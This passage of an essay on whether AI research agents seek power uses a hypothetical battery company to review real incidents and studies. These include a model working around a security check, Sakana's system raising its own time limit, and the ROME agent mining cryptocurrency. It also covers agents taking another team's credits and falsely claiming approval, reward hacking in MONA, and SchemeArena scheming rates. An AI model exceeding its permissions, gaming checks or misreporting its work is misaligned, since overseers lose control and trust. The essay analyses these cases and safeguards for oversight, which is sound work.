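The simplest explanation is persistence. In the NanoGPT case, all the model gained from a public entry was finishing the contest as the organisers defined it. In the other case, it sought access it had not been given, which is a kind of power, but apparently as a shortcut to the answer its user wanted. This is a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the model sought extra access to help with its task and didn't need to like power to do so.

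Forgetting probably explains some of the behaviour too. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support from an analysis of 95 failed runs of systems made up of several AI agents. The original error typically occurred about 18 per cent of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. The researchers used an AI model to annotate the runs. They studied only failed runs, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

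One run they recount, from another team's published records, shows how badly an observer can misjudge a motive from a single action. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for information over the company chat. It was logged in as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A security officer who saw only the renamed account might suspect impersonation, but the whole run looks like confusion.

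Forgetting can't explain everything at OpenAI, though. The model that worked around the security check described the check while doing it.

It would be easier to believe that the model wanted power if it had gathered access it had no use for, concealed it, or kept it after the task was over. Its openness in the second case is evidence against such a motive. The closest example in OpenAI's account is a low-severity incident in which the model noticed that a computing resource was missing and began exploring other machines. It tried to get into some that belonged to other employees, without success and for no good reason, but this could equally have been a clumsy search for the missing resource.

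A confidential formula on a public website does the battery company the same damage whatever the motive, but the motive matters more when choosing a remedy. Reminding the system of its instructions should help if it forgot them, and a quick way to ask for permission may help if it was too persistent. Neither would do much about a system that sought power for its own sake.

### What happens when experimenters supply a goal

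OpenAI's incidents were not controlled experiments. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate what makes AI agents scheme in *SchemeArena*, where they define scheming as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. They built 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless short task, such as auditing a bank's security, and the tools to do it. They could then add a long-term goal, pressure (for example, a threat to end the agent's contract), hints about how to pursue the goal, or monitoring.

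With none of these present, the agents schemed in 21.71 to 31.93 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2.01 to 8.49 percentage points. A stated long-term goal raised the rate to between 74.43 per cent (OpenAI's o1) and 81.20 per cent (the small open model Qwen3-8B) across the four models. Combining pressure with the goal made little further difference.

The long-term goals that Ruan and colleagues added were themselves power-seeking goals, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that long-term goals lead to power-seeking. In the bank example, the agent's long-term goal was to establish persistent access and make the bank depend on the agent. The experiment shows that models given such a goal will often pursue it without the user's knowledge, but it doesn't show what they would do with a long-term goal like finding a better electrolyte.

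The absolute rates are also hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during a trial that included both a goal and a hint. They reported that their AI judge identified scheming with 83.03 per cent accuracy, 83.03 per cent precision and 100 per cent recall against human labels. Accuracy and precision can only be equal here if the judge labelled practically every run in the checked sample as scheming. The check therefore shows little about how well the judge recognises innocent behaviour, which matters most for the scheming rates of 22 to 32 per cent found without any added goal. Even so, the jump of roughly 50 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

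Ruan and colleagues compared having a stated goal with having no stated goal. They did not compare goals with different time horizons, such as one day and one year, and left longer horizons to future work. Research on how to train agents provides a more direct test of the effect of horizon length.

### MONA: long plans without long rewards

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to stop agents from learning harmful plans that their supervisors can't recognise. It focuses on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and especially on hacks that take several steps. The method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", has much in common with the chief chemist's daily scores.

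Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ the reward for the next one, and γ the discount rate. An early action can therefore be worthwhile only because of what it makes possible later. MONA trains the agent to maximise

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is a supervisor's judgement of how much the current step will help in the long run. The supervisor has to make this judgement without seeing what the step led to. The agent can still learn to take steps that only make sense as part of a long plan, but it learns them because the supervisor can see their value.

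Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while under MONA the incentive covers only the current state, its reward and the supervisor's approval. A MONA agent might still try to mislead the supervisor about the present step, but it has no incentive to prepare a trick for a later one.

The researchers tested the method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, held-back tests. The version trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests.

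The second setting used invented loan applications. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always determined the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model had to rewrite each application without the nationality, then decide using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent avoided the penalty but still scored better than it could have without knowing the nationality, because it had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without the nationality, and its performance didn't change when the researchers altered the nationalities.

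Only the third setting varied the horizon. In a small grid world, an agent was meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. An agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and collect two rewards. The agent earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 points for each move. As an invented example, suppose that pushing in one box takes 5 moves, while blocking the camera and pushing in both takes 20. The first route then earns 0.95 and the second earns 1.80, but an agent that looks only five moves ahead does not take the second reward into account.

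Farquhar and colleagues found this pattern as they lengthened the horizon over which training optimised the agent. When the supervisor's guidance was accurate, a horizon of one step was enough for the intended behaviour, and much longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. When the guidance was noisy, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. This is good evidence that a longer training horizon can cause this kind of behaviour, though we can't tell from a grid with two boxes how long a horizon would be dangerous in a laboratory.

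The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can only learn plans whose value the supervisor can recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it. For the battery company, the equivalent would be a screening plan that works but looks foolish to every chemist. Such plans may matter less in normal science, where researchers already agree on many of the methods, but the company would be paying in large part for routes that the chemists would have missed.

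The company would also have to avoid judging steps by their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a second, frozen model took over from the agent, the agent learned to hide nationality in its summaries again. MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, and the agent might have goals that didn't come from this training. In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and presented it as something to understand before much more capable ones arrived.

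### Shah's reassurance and Cohen's warning

How worried the battery company should be depends partly on how developers train the systems it can buy. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and helped develop MONA, is fairly reassuring. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself rather than his employer, he agreed that developers could easily, by accident, train AIs to be deceptive. But he expects them to use reinforcement learning on attempts lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, gives the present limit as a week in the episode's introduction. Shah thinks the natural prediction is an AI that takes opportunities to get a high score by the end of the training period. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal.

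Some experimental evidence supports the first half of this prediction. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that models trained on four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward without being told to.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) considered reinforcement learning agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. They argued that if such an agent aims to maximise its reward, and people might at some point withhold that reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove human control when it gets the chance. They thought the same problem applied to long-term planning agents in general. Because they thought tests were unlikely to reveal the problem in sufficiently capable agents, they proposed that governments should not permit developers to build such agents.

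Michael Cohen explained on the Center for AI Policy Podcast that developers can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to escape, so they have to test it with a fake one. The test stops working once an agent recognises the fake and behaves well to pass. He granted that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but said that nobody has a solid understanding of how to build only those.

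Shah and Cohen disagree less than it first appears, because part of their dispute is about what developers will do. Cohen and his colleagues describe what would follow if developers built very capable agents with long goal horizons, and Shah doubts that current training methods produce such agents. OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act by themselves for "hours, days, or even weeks". That describes the length of tasks and doesn't establish how long the company's training episodes are. But developers have a commercial reason to train systems on the kind of work the systems will do, and Carlsmith's reassurance about short episodes weakens as the episodes get longer.

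They also differ over what happens when an AI trained on short tasks takes on a long one. Shah knows of no argument that rules out habits of deception carrying over from the short tasks, but he doesn't expect it by default. The SchemeArena results are a reason for some caution, because those models took up long-term goals from their instructions without any new training. A company that relies on short training episodes would still need to think about what it writes in the brief for a two-year project.

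The disagreement over testing is perhaps the hardest to settle. Shah expects many of the underlying problems to show up early enough for developers to work on them, as they did at OpenAI. He accepts that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to succeed, so safety methods would have to keep working past that point. Cohen thinks years of successful tests on weaker agents would be weak evidence about an agent that can recognise a test. OpenAI's experience doesn't show who is right, because its model mostly didn't hide what it was doing.

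Cohen has also proposed a design that would avoid the problem by giving the agent a short goal horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and seeks only reward in the current episode, which ends before the door opens. It may be able to predict how its advice will affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. Cohen concedes that such an agent would be inconvenient for work that needs constant contact with the economy. A battery laboratory might tolerate this better than a trading firm, since testing a cell over a thousand charges takes months anyway. But the agent could not order a charging machine itself and would have to persuade someone to order one after the door opened.

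## What changes when the researcher controls money, equipment and computing power?

Cohen's sealed-room agent can't buy anything, and the battery company would probably find that too restrictive. An AI manager that needs a signature for every bottle of solvent will lose weeks to paperwork. The company therefore has to decide how much control to give the AI, and the size of the budget matters less than what the AI is allowed to do with it.

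### Spending, moving and raising

The most cautious choice is to give the AI a fixed allowance to spend as it likes, and nothing more. Suppose a full battery test of a thousand charges costs twenty times as much as a short screening test, and the allowance covers 100 full tests. The AI could test 100 mixtures in full. Or it could screen 1,000 mixtures, which costs as much as 50 full tests, and put the best 50 through the full test. That would let it consider ten times as many mixtures for the same money. Since cells wasted on hopeless mixtures leave fewer for promising ones, the AI has a good reason to economise.

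The AI would still have some use for more money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, includes a result much like Tarsney's, that extra options can't make an agent worse off if it gives up nothing to get them. But if the AI's allowance is fixed, the only permitted way to do better is to spend carefully.

The company might also let the AI move resources between projects, for example by shifting machines between the electrolyte project and a second one on faster charging. If the AI's goal covers both projects, this is economising on a larger scale. If its goal covers only the electrolyte, the second project's machines are extra resources that the company has given it the means to take.

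The company could also let the AI increase its own allowance by asking the board for money, winning outside grants or renting out idle computing time. Getting more resources would then be part of its job, so it would be hard to tell from the outside whether it wanted more than the search needs. It would also get plenty of practice at persuading people to give it money, a skill it could use for other purposes.

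### When next year's money depends on this year's results

Suppose an AI manager gets 100 units of money a year for two years, and each unit it spends on research gives one result. It could spend 20 of the first year's units on a polished demonstration that produces no results but persuades the board to raise the second year's budget to 130. It would then finish with 210 results instead of 200, so the demonstration is worth making. If the second year's budget is fixed at 100, the demonstration only reduces the total by 20 results.

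If the manager's goals cover only the first year, the demonstration also reduces its total by 20 results, with nothing to make up for the loss. A manager that cares somewhat less about the second year should make the demonstration only if it values a second-year result at more than two-thirds of a first-year result. A renewable budget therefore gives a manager a reason to build up resources only if its goals extend past the renewal date.

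Tying next year's budget to the review also affects what the manager tells the board. If a promising mixture fails in month eleven, just before the review, the manager could lose part of that budget by reporting the failure. If both years' money were settled in advance, it would have much less to lose by being honest.

An AI manager that can carry over unspent money may sensibly save for an expensive test, but the reserve is also a form of power because it is useful for nearly anything. Making unspent money expire prevents this, but can encourage wasteful spending. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the financial year as in an average week before it. The information technology projects the agencies bought that week also had lower quality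 ratings. An AI with an expiring allowance might well buy solvents it hardly needs at the end of each budget year, but these would give it little it could use for anything else.

### How scientists and officials pursue funds

People have long managed renewable research budgets. *Laboratory Life* (1979), by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, draws on about two years that Latour spent observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California. The scientists there often talked about credit, and Latour and Woolgar thought that credit in the sense of credibility explained more of what they did than a desire for recognition as a reward. A grant pays for the equipment and staff that produce data. The scientists turn the data into articles, and colleagues who find the articles convincing are more willing to believe and fund their next project.

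On this account, credibility is valuable because the scientist can reinvest it, and the cycle has no final objective beyond continuing. If this is right, a scientist who cares only about hormones and one who cares only about running a large laboratory will behave in much the same way. But this is an interpretation of a single laboratory in a very competitive field, and other observers might have seen more curiosity and less investment.

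In 2017 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research, reported that 10 per cent of the investigators it funded received more than 40 per cent of the funding. It also found that output rose with funding, but less than proportionally. In May that year it proposed assigning points to each grant and limiting each investigator to 21 points, equal to about three standard research grants. It expected the cap to affect about 6 per cent of its investigators and free enough money for about 1,600 new awards.

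Many researchers objected. Some disputed the NIH's evidence of diminishing returns, and others said the points would penalise collaboration and training. In June the NIH dropped the cap and promised money for researchers in the early and middle stages of their careers instead. The concentration of funds doesn't show that the leading investigators wanted money for its own sake, since good scientists should win more grants than weaker ones. The cap's failure is probably more instructive for the battery company, because limiting people who already held large budgets proved harder than finding new money for everyone else. That is a reason to set an AI's limit before its programme grows.

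In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen argued that officials seek ever-larger budgets because their salary, reputation, power and patronage tend to rise with the budget of the bureau they run. In his theory, the official also knows what the bureau's work costs, while the legislature that pays for it doesn't, and can offer the legislature a single package to accept or refuse.

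Suppose Q units of a service are worth 10Q − Q² to the legislature and cost 6 each. The legislature would do best with two units, which are worth 16 and cost 12. The official who runs the bureau offers four units or none. Four units are worth 24 and cost 24, so the legislature has no reason to refuse, and the bureau gets twice the budget that would be best for the legislature.

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected in 1974 that an official gets little from money that the work itself uses up. The official can enjoy the discretionary budget, the part left over after meeting the necessary costs, and Niskanen later accepted this. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small unit with interesting work close to ministers, and will give up large budgets to get it. Legislatures also have more control than Niskanen assumed,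 because they can audit a bureau or compare it with others.

The objection about discretionary money applies to the battery company. An AI that manages ten million euros already promised to suppliers has less power than one that can spend half a million without approval.

### What carries over to a system with no career

An AI manager has no salary or pension, so it lacks most of the motives that Niskanen attributed to his official. It still has the official's advantage in knowledge. After a year it will know much better than the board whether the search needs thirty charging machines or sixty, and it could ask for sixty when thirty would be enough.

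Latour and Woolgar's cycle applies to an AI better than Niskanen's motives do, because it doesn't depend on personal reward. A scientist who cares only about curing a disease still needs a grant next year, and so would an AI whose goal extended into next year. People also get bored with writing applications and want to go home, which is roughly why Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, and an AI might have fewer reasons to stop.

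The company could produce the behaviour even if no AI wanted a bigger budget. Suppose it runs ten AI managers, gives the most money each year to those with the best reports, and copies the winners' settings. If exaggerated reports attract money, the company will end up with more managers that exaggerate. Something similar happens in academic science, where laboratories that win many grants also train many of the next generation of scientists.

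A company can, however, inspect and repeat an AI's work in ways that no funder can with a professor. If an AI claims that it needs twice the computing time, the company can run the same system with both amounts and compare the results. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for AI agents that do research on AI, gives each agent a total budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. Experimenters can make this kind of comparison by changing the total while keeping everything else the same.

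### Agents that work within an allowance

In *RSIGym*, separate software enforces the budget. It checks how much is left before each operation and stops a training run if the money runs out. The agent can see its balance at any time and decides how to divide it. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), on AI agents that run studies with human participants, describes a looser arrangement in which the coding agent adjusts the time limit on its own programs, up to a ceiling it can't change.

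An agent with a reason to economise may still be bad at it. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues asked five leading agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more of their budget they would need, and to warn when they were unlikely to finish. More capable agents were only somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models can sensibly divide one allowance among easy, medium and hard problems, and concluded that they struggle to. An AI manager might therefore ask for more money than it needs because it can't tell how much it needs.

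Training helps agents keep to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), researchers rewarded agents for finishing tasks within a stated budget. The agents learned to combine requests to other software, and on one set of tasks the improvement extended to budgets they hadn't met in training. Agents rewarded only for finishing the task kept to their budgets much less reliably. No method made agents comply perfectly, which is a good reason to enforce the limit from outside as well.

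Some research agents already move resources between lines of work. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes nine agents that divide themselves into teams, each with its own research direction. When a team's last ten or so experiments have brought no improvement, the agents reopen the discussion and may merge, split or rebalance the teams if the affected teams agree. In one test on training a small language model, the group needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65.

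These agents have little reason to hold on to resources, because they all work towards the same final program and the total computing allowance is fixed. If another team can use the machines better, giving them up helps everyone. That would change if the designers rewarded each team for its own results. A team could then use its right to refuse a reorganisation to protect its share, much as well-funded scientists resisted the NIH's cap.

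### The AI Scientist's time limit

The best-known early case of an AI extending its own resources dates from 2024. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had built a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, ran experiments and wrote papers about them. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which introduced the system, reports that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues' collection of surprising AI behaviour, it raised the limit from two hours to four. In another run, it made a program relaunch itself, and the processes multiplied until a person intervened.

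Many people took this as a sign that the system had gone rogue. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes Jimmy Koppel, who looked into the case and was unimpressed. The coding tool Sakana used shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is a timeout, an obvious fix is to allow more time. The code Sakana released contained no instruction to leave the limit alone, and the limit the system changed seems to have been in the experiment script it was supposed to edit.

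The system almost certainly sought the extra time for its current experiment. Nothing suggests that it was saving time for later, or could have. It already had a fixed limit of two hours, but the limit was written where the system could change it. Enforcing the limit from outside the script would have prevented that. Extra time would still have been useful, because the experiment needed more than two hours, but the system's best remaining option would have been to shorten the experiment.

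### ROME and the cryptocurrency miner

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers working with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, describes a more alarming case from the training of a coding agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in. When the alerts continued, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

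By their account, the agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of the graphics processors assigned to training. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone past the firewall. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reported that the agent, ROME, had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The researchers had written only that the behaviours were "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools. Commenters on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a LessWrong post, noticed that The Block's explanation went further than the researchers' own. Some also thought that a different model, which was producing training examples for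 ROME, might have been responsible.

One commenter quoted a follow-up statement from the social network X, attributed to Alibaba, which said that a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server had departed from its instructions and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create something suspicious to investigate. This account is second-hand, and Alibaba did not immediately respond when The Block asked for comment. If it is accurate, the model simulated the miner for its current task, not to earn money. If the model was mining to earn money, it could only have used the proceeds later or elsewhere, and this would be a rare case of an AI gathering resources for later use. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

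A fixed allowance would have made little difference in either case, because the agent used processors that the researchers had already provided. The missing restriction was on what it could do with them. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the researchers tightened their restrictions afterwards. Mining also shows how an agent could get around a fixed allowance, by turning computing time that would otherwise expire into coins it can keep. An allowance is only fixed if the agent can't make this kind of exchange.

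### A test with another team's credits

Incidents like these have no comparison group. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a controlled test of ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget was short. The agent could scale services back and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Shortcuts in other tasks included submitting a job through a better account that wasn't the agent's own and disabling the cost controls that were about to end a training run.

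The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The experimenters also varied the conditions, with 210 runs per condition. The counts below are calculated from the totals and differences they reported, and cover all seven tasks.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
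| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Policy is vague, official route works | 14 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route fails | 37 |

Agents almost never took a shortcut that didn't help, even when they were free to, so they were probably not collecting resources for their own sake. In 83 of the 86 runs reviewed, the agent took a shortcut aimed at the task, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference to the rate.

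Three tasks, including the budget task, produced 73 of the 86 cases. In one version of the budget task, scaling services back left a gap of 500 credits and the official route was blocked. GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the gap and left the task unfinished. In another version, Gemini 3 Flash said finance had approved a transfer that nobody had approved, though the researchers don't think such statements prove deliberate deception.

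The agents that took credits already had a fixed allowance, but it was too small for the job. That shortage gave them the reason to take more, so holding the budget fixed would not have helped. Removing the transfer tool would have prevented the transfers, and giving the agents another acceptable way to finish might have weakened their reason for making them. When the researchers repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three worst tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. With an approved way to report the obstacle, the number fell to four. A simple reminder of the policy had the same effect, and the sample is small. Still, the result fits the instrument-buying model, in which a quick answer to a request removed the reason to break the rule.

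The battery company could easily copy this. It could tell its AI manager that "there isn't enough money for this" is an acceptable report, and make sure that saying so doesn't reduce next year's budget. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks were too short to test the budget protection. No agent could save credits for a later project or earn a larger allowance by doing well, so the experiment doesn't show how the same models would behave in something like Latour and Woolgar's cycle.

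## What changes when the researcher can act on the physical world?

The battery company can buy a charging machine, but somebody still has to fill the cells, load them and notice when one starts to swell. The company could leave this to its technicians or let the AI manager run the equipment. Running the equipment would give the AI actuation, the ability to act on the physical world. Many people would hesitate longer over this than over letting the AI control the budget, because a wrong command could start a fire.

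### How a self-driving laboratory works

Chemists often describe experimental work as a cycle of four steps: design, make, test and analyse. In the electrolyte search, designing means choosing the next forty mixtures, making means blending the solvents and filling the cells, and testing means charging and discharging the cells. Analysing means using the measurements to judge which mixtures look promising, and that judgement guides the next design. A self-driving laboratory runs the whole cycle by machine.

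In an automated laboratory, different programs issue different commands. An optimisation program or a language model picks the mixtures and writes them as a list of settings. A scheduler, which is ordinary software, decides which machine does what and when. Drivers turn an instruction such as "add 0.2 millilitres" into movements of a pump. The instrument saves its data, analysis software extracts the numbers, and the program that picked the last batch uses them to pick the next. A language model may therefore issue only one kind of command. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), much of the autonomy comes from schedulers, calibrated instruments and error handling written for the particular field.

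AI-controlled laboratories are older than language models. King credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990. King's robot Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, ran them and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, screened possible drugs and used the results of each round to choose which to test next.

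*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a laboratory's autonomy in terms of who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory may run all night unattended and still depend on a person to choose the objective and judge the evidence.

### Does a robot arm supply a reason?

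A robot arm gives an AI new ways to act without changing its goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats autonomy in general as a property of how people deploy a system, so the danger depends on which actions are available to the system and how much harm an error could do.

In terms of Carlsmith's comparison, the arm raises the chance that a forbidden plan would succeed, but it also improves the permitted option, because the AI can now get its results without waiting for a technician. It isn't obvious in general which effect is larger.

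Physical work can still give an AI an indirect reason to seek power. Testing a battery cell over a thousand charges takes months, and a power cut or a careless colleague can ruin the test. If the company rewards the AI only when a cell passes, the AI gains from having spare machines, a protected power supply and staff who leave its experiments alone, and from not being switched off before the test ends. These incentives come from the goal and the long wait for a result, so an AI scored daily could use the same robot arm without having them.

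An AI can improve its grade on an essay by writing what the grader likes, but it can't make a cell last longer by describing it well. King points out that nature is honest, in that it may be hard to understand but isn't trying to deceive the scientist. Training on physical outcomes therefore removes the incentive to flatter a grader, but it rewards the AI for controlling whatever affects the outcome, which may be a lot.

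The reward also depends on a recorded number, and an AI that runs the equipment may be able to change that number without improving the cell. It could charge the cells to slightly less than the target voltage, which usually makes them last longer, but record the target voltage. This is similar to blocking the camera in the MONA experiment.

A result can be wrong without any cheating. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year roadmap for automated laboratories, describes an autonomous laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Many turned out to be ordered versions of known disordered materials, and one was already in the training data. The robots worked correctly, but the automated analysis was worse than an expert would have accepted. The roadmap recommends checking high-consequence actions against measurements that the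 agent does not control. The battery company could do this by sending its best cells to an outside laboratory.

Accidents are probably a more immediate danger than power-seeking. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between writing fluent laboratory instructions and understanding their physical effects. It attributes the gap to language models' lack of causal understanding. That claim is contested, but a model with some causal understanding can still get a temperature wrong.

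### Acting on the world without a robot

An AI may be able to act on the world without a robot. When OpenAI's model posted its NanoGPT result on GitHub, other contestants used the method in their own work. An AI that can publish code can change what runs on other people's computers, and one with a browser and a payment card can have chemicals delivered.

Cloud laboratories make the connection even more direct, because customers send an experiment as code and robots and technicians at a central facility carry it out. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that a language-model agent has already learned one facility's scripting language from its documentation and used it to run chemical reactions from start to finish. A person could design an experiment in one country and have robots perform it in another. The roadmap describes a proposal for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities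 and form a security consortium, as gene-synthesis companies have done. For now, this kind of screening is mostly voluntary.

The battery company could therefore ban its AI from the robots and still let it act on the physical world by leaving it an internet connection and a supplier account. Network access, publishing and ordering need their own permissions, even if the AI never operates a machine.

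### An agent that chooses measurements but can't run the instrument

A research group based mainly in Toronto has built a system that separates choosing an experiment from operating the equipment. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, connected Claude Opus 5 to an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and identifies its parts by mass. The agent decided which samples to measure and interpreted the results. Each measurement, or injection, went through the same steps:

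1. Before the campaign, the agent drafted limits: the objective, the measurement method, the amount injected, the number of injections and the samples it could use. A researcher approved them once and separately switched on the agent's permission to act.
2. The agent requested a measurement. Software on the laboratory's server checked the request against the limits and confirmed that nobody had triggered the emergency stop.
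3. A database service confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the right project.
4. A service on the instrument's own computer checked that the method was on an approved list, that the instrument was available and that the queue had room. Only then did the laboratory's software run the measurement.
5. Another program noticed the finished result and started a new turn for the agent.

The agent could not send commands directly to the instrument, approve its own campaign or edit the record of its actions. It needed no further permission to act within its limits. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

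The researchers tested the system on a reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine into an orange dye. The agent proposed testing six oxidants (chemicals that drive the reaction) at four doses each, plus four controls, in 28 small wells on a plate. Chemists reviewed the proposal, and people did all the mixing by hand. The best well contained the highest dose of potassium permanganate and reached about 30 per cent of the theoretical yield. The best wells of the next three oxidants produced at most about 8 per cent as much dye as that well, and their results were too close together to rank. Some oxidants used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye, so the agent could not identify the best wells just by how much starting material had disappeared.

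The software blocked or deferred 12 requests out of 465 tool calls. Eleven of these interventions managed the flow of requests, for example by stopping the agent from queuing the same well twice. The other came when the agent tried to submit an injection before the researcher had given it permission to act. The agent then posted the request in the project's chat room and waited for the researcher to enable it. This is good evidence that the checks work on an agent that isn't trying to get round them, but weak evidence that they would work on one that is. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, and it can't interrupt an injection already under way.

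The most instructive failure began about twenty minutes after the researcher approved the campaign, when they asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record without passing through the approval step. The change was harmless, but it showed, as Sakana's time limit did, that a limit is only as secure as the place where it is stored.

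Because the agent measured every well, the campaign didn't show how good the agent was at choosing between them. So the researchers replayed the saved data through a simulated instrument, which revealed a well's result only when the agent selected that well. They ran 23 campaigns with different limits. The table compares some of these campaigns with picking wells at random.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns in which the agent identified the best well | Chance that a random choice includes it |
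|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 0 of 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 of 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 of 3 | 43% |
| 28 | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. Random order is a weak baseline, because a chemist who measured the highest dose of each oxidant first would have reached the best well within six injections, though that rule works only if a high dose is best. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with other informed strategies.

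When the agent was allowed 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on its 21st injection, although its instructions were to use as few as possible. In this one run, the size of the allowance apparently influenced the agent more than the instruction to use few injections.

### X-ray experiments under looser limits

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, gave their agents more freedom. One scientist directed a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 at a synchrotron, a large machine that produces intense X-rays, to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. The work took three sessions and more than 50 active hours. One agent led the team, and others ran the equipment, analysed the data, steered the search and wrote reports.

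| Responsibility | Liu and colleagues | Luthra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | Researcher, approving the agent's draft | Scientist, who revised it during the sessions |
| Choosing the next measurement | Agent | Statistical program that the agents set up and modified |
| Running the instrument | Laboratory software, using approved methods | Standard control software, on an agent's commands |
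| Judging the evidence | Agent, with later checks by chemists | Agents and scientist together |

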